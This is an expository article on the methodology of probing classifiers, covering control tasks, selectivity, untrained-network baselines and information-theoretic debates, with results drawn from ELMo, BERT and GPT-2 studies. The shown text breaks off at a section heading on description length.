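# Telling apart probes that read a model's knowledge from probes that learn the task

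## Probes and the two explanations of a high score

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether those activations carry some property of the input. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers began using probes in the mid-2010s on image classifiers and language-processing systems, and have since used them to test whether a language model's activations carry the part of speech of a word, the location of a named place, or whether a statement is true. Probes take little compute to train and often score high, but researchers have disagreed about what a high score means for almost as long as the method has existed.

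### How a probe works

A neural network processes its input in steps called layers. A language model first turns each token, usually a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers, and each layer then computes new lists from the previous ones. The list for a given token at a given layer is called its activations, or its representation. In the base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, each list has 768 numbers. Each layer computes its output using weights learned during training. Freezing the weights means keeping them fixed, so training the probe cannot change what the network computes.

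The word "watch" is a noun in "she bought a watch" and a verb in "they watch the door". To find out whether a model represents the difference, a researcher collects sentences in which people have marked the nouns and verbs, runs them through the frozen model, and stores each marked word's vector at one layer along with its label. An algorithm then trains the probe on most of these pairs, adjusting the probe's own parameters until its predictions fit the labels. The researcher scores the probe on the remaining pairs, which were held out of training, because a flexible classifier can memorize its training examples. The method has hardly changed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a linear probe predicts from a model's activations which of nine sentences the experimenters injected into them. The model's weights stay fixed, and the accuracy is measured on held-out trials.

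A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, adds a constant, and outputs "noun" if the total is above zero. With more than two labels, it computes one such sum per label, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. For a vector *h*, this is softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *A* and *b* hold the numbers that the probe learns. A multilayer probe adds a step, giving softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. This step lets the probe respond to combinations of features. If the vector marked nouns with two features of the same sign and verbs with two features of opposite signs, no weighted sum could separate them, but a multilayer probe could. The drawback is that a multilayer probe has much more capacity. For a vector of 1,000 numbers and two labels, a linear probe has about 2,000 numbers to adjust, while a multilayer probe with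 1,000 hidden units has about a million.

A probe's accuracy depends on its threshold, so many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example, say a noun, above a random negative one. If two nouns score 0.9 and 0.4 and two verbs score 0.6 and 0.2, the noun scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks negative examples above positive ones more often than not.

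### From thermometers to craftspeople

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing, traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to every layer of an image classifier. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, a linear probe's error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last of sixteen blocks, with improvement at nearly every block.

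Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the image than the pixels do, since each layer computes its output from the previous one. Alain and Bengio concluded that their probes measure how conveniently a layer arranges the information. They compared a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person who needs to escape the lion can use only the picture.

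In the same paper, Alain and Bengio also trained probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before the network had learned anything. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across its layers, even though the weights were random. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs might overfit, which would make its readings meaningless. They thought it was too early to use multilayer probes, partly because training one no longer has a single best solution.

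A probe with a million adjustable parameters might contribute a good deal to its own score. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. When a probe scores well, they ask, does the representation encode the linguistic structure, or "has the probe just learned the task?" Later work has kept this form of the question. They take the second possibility seriously because, if the activations preserve everything about the sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task learnable from the sentence itself. A high score would then reflect the probe and its training data.

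Which explanation is correct matters for probes meant to detect whether a language model is lying, because their users want to know what the model represents as true. A probe that learned from its labels to sort statements into true and false could score just as well without providing any evidence of what the model represents.

### Three ways to learn the task

"Learning the task" covers three different things, and a test that catches one of them can miss the others.

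A probe can memorise the label for each word, and testing it on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out if they contain words from the training sentences. For example, a probe that has learned to recognise "table" from its vector and label it "noun" will be right about "table" in held-out sentences too. The gain can be large. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that giving each word its most frequent tag, regardless of the sentence, gets 89.9% of tags right on a standard corpus with 45 parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang measure a probe's capacity for this kind of memorising with control tasks, which assign labels at random to word types. They subtract the control-task score from the real score to get what they call selectivity.

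A probe cannot succeed by memorising one label for "watch", because the word can be a noun or a verb. But it can still compute the label from other information in the activations. If the vector for "watch" encodes that the previous word was "a", the probe can learn that a word after "a" is probably a noun, even if the model does not represent nouns. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its BERT vector alone, out of a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the best layers, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, compared with roughly 12% or less before the first layer had mixed in any context. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that there is a sharp line between reading a model's knowledge and learning the task. They describe a continuum from activations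 that contain nothing useful to activations that spell out the linguistic structure, with most real cases somewhere between. Limits on the probe's size, measures of how much effort the probe needs, and comparisons with untrained networks are all relevant to whether a probe is computing the answer itself.

Finally, a probe can pick up a different property that matches the labels. Suppose every noun in the training set names a physical object. The probe may have learned to detect physical objects instead of nouns. If so, it will still score well on held-out examples from the same set, but it will fail on nouns such as "arrival" and "honesty". The probe reads a property that the model represents, but not the one it was meant to detect. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, found a similar problem in probes for sentence structure. They trained the probes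 on ordinary text and tested them on grammatical sentences with nonsense words. Scores fell for every model they tried, by an average of 15.4 percentage points for one probe, so the probes had been relying on meaning.

A controlled experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) also shows that a probe can score well by using a feature correlated with the concept it is meant to detect. The activations contained that feature but not the concept. When the two were uncorrelated in the data, the probe scored about 50%, as it should, and its accuracy rose with the correlation. Random labels and smaller probes don't help with this problem, which requires examples in which one property is present without the other, or an intervention on the activations.

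### Untrained networks as a baseline

One way to separate the model's contribution from the probe's is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman did this a year before control tasks were introduced. They built on work by Alexis Conneau and colleagues, who had used untrained networks as a baseline for sentence vectors and found that they beat many trained networks on several tasks. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language at the time, on four objectives: predicting the next word, translating English into German, predicting a neighbouring sentence, and reproducing the input. For the baseline, they gave the same architecture random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on each frozen encoder.

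Zhang and Bowman trained probes on part-of-speech tagging, the full version of the noun-or-verb example, and on supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,327 labels describing how it combines with the words around it. Both datasets had about 50,000 sentences, and Zhang and Bowman repeated everything with 10% and with 1% of the probe's training sentences. The table gives accuracies in percent for the untrained encoder and for the bidirectional language model trained on the most text, each at its better layer above the word vectors.

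| Task | Probe's training data | Untrained encoder | Trained language model | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.7 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

A probe trained on all the labelled data identified 93.7% of parts of speech correctly from a network with random weights. Anyone who saw only that score would have concluded that the network knew grammar well. The score was even higher than those of the encoders trained to reproduce their input. With 1% of the labels, the untrained encoder fell below the most-frequent-tag rule on both part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, while the trained model lost only about two points on the first task and nine on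 the second.

Zhang and Bowman proposed that random layers mix the words of a sentence together without destroying them, and that a probe with enough examples can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to name neighbouring words, and the untrained encoders did better than every trained one. If the tagging probes used only word identities, the untrained encoders should have done better at tagging too. They didn't, so the trained vectors must contain other information that helps with tagging.

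It is less clear whether that something is part of speech. Kunz and Kuhlmann object that a trained encoder may only compress the context better, or select more useful parts of it, and that no baseline can rule this out while so little is known about what the vectors contain. They also object to cutting the training data, because nobody has shown that any particular number of examples is too few to learn the task from scratch. In their experiments on grammatical relations in BERT, small training sets gave the wrong ranking. Probes on the context-free input vectors outscored probes on layer 6 with up to 512 examples on one task and 1,024 on the other, and only more data reversed the order. The input vectors were trained, not random, so this result does not contradict the table. But it does mean that a score that holds up on little data may reflect easy shortcuts.

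The size of the gap between trained and untrained networks depends heavily on the test. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) averaged results over 247 grammatical tasks in 42 languages, with at most 2,000 training examples each. Probes reached 90.4% on the trained multilingual BERT, 73.5% on a model with random layers on top of the trained word vectors, and 67.0% on a fully random model. Always guessing the most common label gives 41.0%. Shuffling the words of the sentence changed the random models' scores by less than a point, which fits Zhang and Bowman's view that probes on such models rely on word identity. Where the gap is small, the test set may be the cause. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) attributes most of the similarity between trained and random encoders on one popular family of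 tests to biased items, and finds a clear difference once those items are removed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the baseline into a significance test. The test runs the same probe on *B* randomised copies of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. If *k* of them do, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1), so with 100 copies it cannot go below about 0.01. On film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of BERT. They did not score significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer, although they were starting to score higher in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech scored significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

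That does not mean that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words and remains after passing through random layers, as *The Dead Salmons* points out. The same leakage appears in current models, even with methods that train no probe. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for meaningful features in single dimensions scores 0.80 on Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 on a copy with random weights, where chance is 0.5. Comparison with the untrained baseline therefore measures how much training adds to what the input already supplies, for a given probe and number of labels. It cannot show whether the probe detects the intended property or a matching one. If the trained model represents physical objects better than its random copy does, a probe meant to detect nouns that instead detects objects will comfortably beat the baseline.

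## Control tasks and whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels

Comparing a trained model with an untrained network does not show how much a probe could memorise from the trained model's activations. Control tasks measure this by training the same type of probe on the same activations, but with random labels that the model cannot have learned.

### Building the control task

To build a control for part-of-speech tagging, a researcher lists every word type in the corpus, meaning each distinct word as opposed to each occurrence of it, and draws one tag at random for each. Suppose the draw gives "adverb" for "watch" and "preposition" for "door". The researcher then relabels the whole corpus, training and test sentences alike, so that "watch" counts as an adverb both in "she bought a watch" and in "they watch the door". Hewitt and Liang draw the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real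 data, which keeps common tags common. They train a second probe of the same design on the same activations with the new labels, and subtract its held-out accuracy from that of the real probe:

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

No rule connects "watch" with "adverb", so a probe can do well on the control task only by identifying the word from its vector and recalling that word's tag, which it must learn separately for each word. It can only guess the tags of words absent from the training data. The best possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose word type appears in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

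Hewitt and Liang require the labels to have both structure and randomness. Structure means that every occurrence of a word type gets the same label. If each occurrence of "watch" got its own random tag, nothing a probe learned in training would help it on new sentences. Every probe would score at chance, so the scores wouldn't show which probes memorise easily. Randomness means that the label for each word type is drawn independently. If the researcher instead labelled words by their length or their usual tag, the model might already represent those labels, and a high score could come from either the model's representation or the probe's own learning.

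Hewitt's companion article, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates the problem with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model marks each word with one of two symbols, so it cannot distinguish all three. A probe trained only on these symbols shows where they match the parts of speech and where they don't. But real activations usually also encode the word's identity, so a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and score well on a distinction that the model doesn't make.

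The method works for other word-level tasks if the researcher can find suitable random labels. In dependency edge prediction, the probe must identify the word that a given word depends on, as a subject depends on its verb. The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed label for each word type would not work across sentences of different lengths. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assign each word type one of three rules: always attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

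### What happened on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. They trained probes on the first recurrent layer, using about 40,000 sentences labelled with 45 tags. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5.

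The larger probe scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the control task. It could learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised a lot, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

The multilayer probe for dependency edges did slightly better on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). The simplest probe for this task, a bilinear one that scores pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real labels and 82.4% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang still accept that a researcher might choose a multilayer probe, because some information about sentence structure may be present in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract.

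They then tried to make multilayer probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best for tagging. Accuracy on the real tags stayed at 97.2%, while accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Ten units are apparently enough to separate 45 tags but too few to store an arbitrary tag for every word in the vocabulary. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tagging, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, worked on both tasks with the right penalty. A penalty of 0.1 raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer dependency probe from −0.7 to 6.2, though accuracy on the real labels fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.

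Dropout, which switches off a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve the selectivity of multilayer probes. With a dropout rate of 0.4, selectivity on tagging fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for the probe with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging. Researchers usually choose such settings to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap doesn't reveal memorisation by word type, because most test words also occur in the training sentences, so the memorised labels also apply to the test set.

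### Which layer represents parts of speech better?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity and added a baseline in which a recurrent layer with random weights processes ELMo's trained word vectors. The table gives accuracies in percent.

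| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Random layer | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

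With the linear probe, the first layer leads on accuracy by 0.6 points and the second leads on selectivity by 5.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it to help guess the tag. The first layer's higher accuracy might then have nothing to do with how it represents parts of speech. With the multilayer probe, the second layer scores slightly below the random layer on real tags. It must still contain other information that helps predict the tag, because a probe on it has much less access to word identity than a probe on the random layer.

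*Designing and Interpreting Probes* concludes that the result "merely reopens the question". Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answered it by giving the probe the word's identity. They trained one probe on the context-free word vector together with a layer's activations, and another on the word vector alone. The difference between the two scores measures what the layer adds beyond the word's identity. Under the older method of subtracting a separate word-vector score, the first layer led by 0.20 bits to 0.16 on a set of 17 coarse tags. With word identity supplied to both layers, it led by 0.22 to 0.20. The first layer does make parts of speech more accessible to a linear probe, but about half of its apparent lead came from word identity. Selectivity had correctly exposed a problem with ranking the layers by accuracy, but the reversed ranking it produced was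 also wrong.

### Does the control reward the wrong thing?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need controls but object to the control task. Tagging is hard because words are ambiguous. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb elsewhere. In the control task, "love" has the same tag in every sentence, so the control leaves out the part of tagging that requires context. They point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task optimally. The table returns the label a word had in training and, for new words, the most common label overall.

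Hewitt and Liang could reply that they meant the control task to be solvable with a lookup table. They built it to measure memorisation by word type, and such a task does that well. A probe also has to recover the word from a vector that encodes the context too, because it doesn't receive the word itself.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This subtraction is harder to defend, because the two tasks may differ greatly in difficulty and the control can be the easier one. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on two Pythia language models at 19 points during training. For two properties of sentence structure, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity was negative at every point in both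 models. The control labels depended on word identity, which the probes could easily read from the activations, while the true labels depended mostly on context. Yet selectivity on both properties rose steadily during training, so the probes were extracting something the models had learned, and the negative values did not mean that the activations held nothing relevant. Wang and colleagues recommend caution with results where selectivity is negative.

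Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising probes for memorisation, since people learn a language partly by memorising its words. But selectivity concerns what the probe memorises from its training labels, which isn't part of the model's competence. If a model has learned that "table" is usually a noun and encodes this in its vectors, even a small probe may be able to read it. A stronger objection is that choosing probes for high selectivity may mean choosing probes that are too weak. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their multilayer probe often mistook singular proper nouns for plural ones, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", and suspected that it was combining a plural ending with signs of a proper noun. Pimentel and colleagues see this as a reason to use the most accurate probe available, since it makes fewer mistakes overall. Their advice follows from a broader claim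 that learning a task is no different from reading it from the activations.

### Control accuracy depends on the activations too

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". If so, it shouldn't matter much which network supplies the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. They used a linear probe, a multilayer probe and a prompting method that has no separate classifier. The last method trains 200 vectors placed before the input and takes the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction. The table gives accuracies in percent.

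| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Real tags, reset | Random tags, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

All three methods did worse on the random tags when the model was reset to an untrained state, and prompting fell almost to the 6.6% from always guessing the most common label. The two baselines, random tags and the reset model, lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8, which would make it the method most likely to have learned the task, but it learned almost nothing about the real tags on the reset model, which would make it the least likely. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

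They are right, though the effect doesn't always go in the same direction. In the ELMo experiments, random layers made the control task easier, raising the linear probe's score on random tags from 71.2% to 75.7%. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors under the random layer, whereas Li and colleagues reset the whole network. In the Pythia models, control scores changed very little during training compared with scores on the real tasks. Control scores depend on how easily a given probe can tell words apart in a given set of vectors, and a model can make that easier or harder without learning anything about grammar.

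The same assumption appears in a mathematical defence of control tasks. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replace accuracy with cross-entropy loss, which is low when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. For real labels *T* and activations *R*, the loss equals

*H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + *D*

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty in the labels, *I*(*T*; *R*) is the information that the activations carry about them, and *D* is how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictions. The same formula applies to the control labels *C*. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

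*I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*C*; *R*) + (*D* for the control − *D* for the real task) + a constant

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the activations, which makes *I*(*C*; *R*) zero. If the probe also falls equally short on both tasks, the difference measures the information about the real labels, up to the constant. The independence assumption doesn't hold for labels attached to word types, because once "watch" is randomly labeled an adverb, any vector that identifies the word also identifies its label.

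Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity should favour the same probes as the alternative control from Pimentel and colleagues, which randomises or strips down the activations and leaves the labels unchanged. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria in three languages. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 means identical rankings. They consider this high because ranking by accuracy and ranking by loss under the same criterion gives similar correlations. These values are still too low to treat the two controls as interchangeable.

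### Random by word type or by example

Many later papers describe control tasks simply as random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs" and recommends that probing studies report control baselines. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) describes a probe that predicts random outputs from the same embeddings. Neither description mentions that all occurrences of a word share a label, so a researcher who follows either one may run a different test.

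If each example gets its own random label, the probe can memorise its training set but cannot predict the labels of new examples, so held-out accuracy will be at chance whatever the probe's size. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), for example, probes on 13 language models sorted examples into three classes with 69% to 91% accuracy, and shuffling the labels brought all of them to about 33%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, citing Hewitt and Liang for the method. On a task with two equally common answers, its control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%.

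When the control score is always at chance, selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The control can still be useful, because a shuffled-label probe that beats chance on held-out data suggests an error in the experiment, such as the same examples appearing in both the training and test sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accurately describes its shuffled labels as a check on the association between labels and representation. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test one of four random answers and treats above-chance accuracy on them as a sign of the probe's capacity. But it scores probes on questions held out of training, where extra capacity wouldn't help. To measure capacity with labels of this kind, a researcher has to look at accuracy on the training examples, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues did in 2017 when they showed that neural networks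 can fit pure noise.

Control labels assigned by word type test for memorisation that carries over to the test set, so they are useless if no test word appears in training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes how many times a letter occurs in a word, keeps all test words out of the training set, and argues that control tasks therefore don't apply. In Wang and colleagues' probes for the frequency of word sequences, no sequence occurred in both training and test data either. The control probes did worse than predicting the average, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

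Control tasks are also hard to build for sentences, because most sentences occur only once, so there is no repeated type to attach a label to. Probes that classify whole statements as true or false face the same problem. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for tagging in six languages, but used untrained networks as the baseline for classifying news articles by topic.

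One solution is to assign random labels according to whatever else the probe might be memorising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can memorise by position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that a probe can succeed only by learning each position's success rate. Beating the second control shows that the probe can separate successes from failures at the same position.

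### What high and low selectivity show

High selectivity on a type-level control means that the probe could not have reached its score on the real task just by memorising an arbitrary label for each word, but it doesn't show that the model represents the property. The probe may have inferred the tag from neighbouring words, or detected another property that coincides with the labels, and neither strategy helps with random tags. In the ELMo table, a linear probe on the random layer had a selectivity of 20.6, even though that layer had learned nothing about how words behave in context. A selectivity of 26.0 also doesn't mean that 26 points of the accuracy came from the model and the rest from the probe, because the control score comes from a different task.

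Low selectivity makes a probe's score poor evidence, because the probe could have done about as well on arbitrary labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses selectivity to filter its results. On a task about the colours of objects, its multilayer probes put the right answer among their top ten predictions at least 82% of the time in all six models. The control probes did as well or better (in one model, 88.2% against the real probe's 82.4%), so the paper rejects all six results. But there are only about eight colours to choose from, so a probe can put most of them in its top ten without reading anything about the object. The paper's conclusion that no information about the particular object is recoverable is therefore too strong, since even a probe that read the object's colour could hardly have scored much better than its control.

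Low selectivity doesn't show that the activations lack the property, because selectivity also depends on the size of the probe. On the same vectors from ELMo's first layer, selectivity was 4.5 for a probe with 1,000 hidden units, 16.6 for one with ten, and 26.0 for a linear probe. A researcher who gets a low value should first try a smaller probe. If accuracy on the real task stays about the same while accuracy on the control task falls, the original probe had more capacity than it needed.

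## How much information is present and how easily it can be extracted

Researchers who use selectivity and similar constraints assume that a probe can be too powerful. Pimentel and colleagues argue that it cannot, and that researchers should always use the probe that scores best. Their argument holds if the purpose of probing is to measure how much information the activations carry about a property. In most later work, researchers reject that premise and study how easily a probe can extract the information.

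### The case for the best-scoring probe

Pimentel and colleagues use "information" in its technical sense. The entropy of a label, *H*(*T*), is the average number of bits it takes to convey the label to someone who knows only how common each label is. For the 16 parts of speech in their English data, it is 3.61 bits. If a person who sees the activations *R* still has *H*(*T* | *R*) bits of uncertainty about the tag, the activations carry

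*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

bits of information about it. This quantity is the mutual information between the tag and the activations, and Pimentel and colleagues take probing to be a way of estimating it.

Nobody knows the true probability *p*(*t* | *r*) of each tag given a vector, so nobody can calculate *H*(*T* | *R*) directly. A probe offers its own probabilities, *q*(*t* | *r*), and its average loss on new examples splits into two parts:

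average of −log *q*(*t* | *r*) = average of −log *p*(*t* | *r*) + average of log [*p*(*t* | *r*) / *q*(*t* | *r*)]

The first part is *H*(*T* | *R*). The second, *D*, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Zhu and Rudzicz used the same split in their defence of control tasks. Subtracting the loss from *H*(*T*) gives

*H*(*T*) − loss = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *D* ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*)

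A probe's loss therefore sets a lower bound on the mutual information. For English, the best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. A better probe has a smaller *D* and brings the bound closer to the true value, so deliberately weakening the probe can only make the estimate worse.

On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a "false dichotomy" when they ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. A probe can learn to predict tags from activations only if the activations carry information about them.

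### Why the activations hold no more than the sentence

The premise has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, applying a function to some data cannot increase the information that the data carry about anything else. BERT computes its activations from the sentence *S*, so

*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*))

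If no two sentences produce the same activations, some function turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying the inequality to that function gives

*I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; *S*)

BERT's activations must then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text does, so we would learn something about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that every sentence has its own activations, because sentences are countable while the possible vectors are not, so two sentences are very unlikely to share exactly the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2 and Llama. If the initial weights are random and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, two different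 prompts have different activations at their last token with probability one. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each model they tested and found no two prompts with the same activations. The theorem covers many of the models that researchers now probe, though not BERT, which isn't decoder-only.

The theorem also holds before any training, so the activations of a network with random weights carry as much mutual information about grammar as those of a trained one. The same is true of facts. The words of "Lima is the capital of Peru" determine what the sentence claims, and the state of the world determines whether the claim is true. Any activations that identify the sentence therefore carry full information about its truth, even in a network that was never trained on text about Peru.

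### Estimates for eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted to know how much BERT's use of context adds in practice. They compared BERT's activations with a control function, which replaces each activation vector with a fixed vector for the word, so that "watch" has the same vector in every sentence. One version used fastText word vectors, which are trained on large amounts of text, and another used one-hot vectors, which initially only identify the word. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying size and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

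For parts of speech, BERT yielded more information than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The largest gain was 8.8% of the tag's entropy, in Korean, and the gain in English was 4.4%. For dependency labels, which describe how a word relates to the word it depends on, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12% (in English) and by less than 5% in five languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging needs little context and is a poor test of what BERT represents.

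The estimated gain for Turkish parts of speech was −4.2%, although in theory no gain can be negative, because BERT's activations identify the word and so contain all the information in its fastText vector. The probes on BERT evidently fell further short of the best possible predictions than the probes on fastText did.

The two controls also show this problem. Both identify the word, so both should carry the same information about its tag. For Tamil, the best probe left 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the tag when given the fastText vector and 1.57 bits when given the one-hot vector. The difference of more than a bit can only reflect how easily a probe could learn the tags from each kind of vector with some 6,000 labelled words. Pimentel and colleagues set out to estimate the amount of information, but their results depended heavily on how easily a probe could extract it.

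### Information that is present but costly to extract

A text can contain information that is very hard to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher, using a public key. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does. In practice, a reader without the private key can learn practically nothing from it. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point with a representation that gives each sentence its own arbitrary whole number. That number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, but it is far less useful.

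Recovering text from activations takes computation, though less than breaking a cipher. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, rebuilds a prompt one token at a time by running candidate tokens through the model and checking which one reproduces the observed activations. Given the activations at every position of a layer in GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats efficient computation as the difficulty, since the correct answer is unique. SIPIT also needs the model's weights to check its guesses, and an ordinary probe does not have them.

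Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right for any property that the input text determines, so a failed probe does not prove that such information is absent. For the same reason, finding that the information is present is trivial. Any vector that identifies a word also determines its random tag, so the activations encode random tags at least as completely as real ones, as measured by mutual information. Mutual information therefore cannot show whether a probe reads the model's knowledge or learns the task itself.

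Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, add that mutual information never ranks any representation above the raw data. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from this that looking for syntax in activations makes little sense. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. That is the better inference, because people plainly find some representations more useful than others. Pimentel and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract and recommending that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

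### Description length

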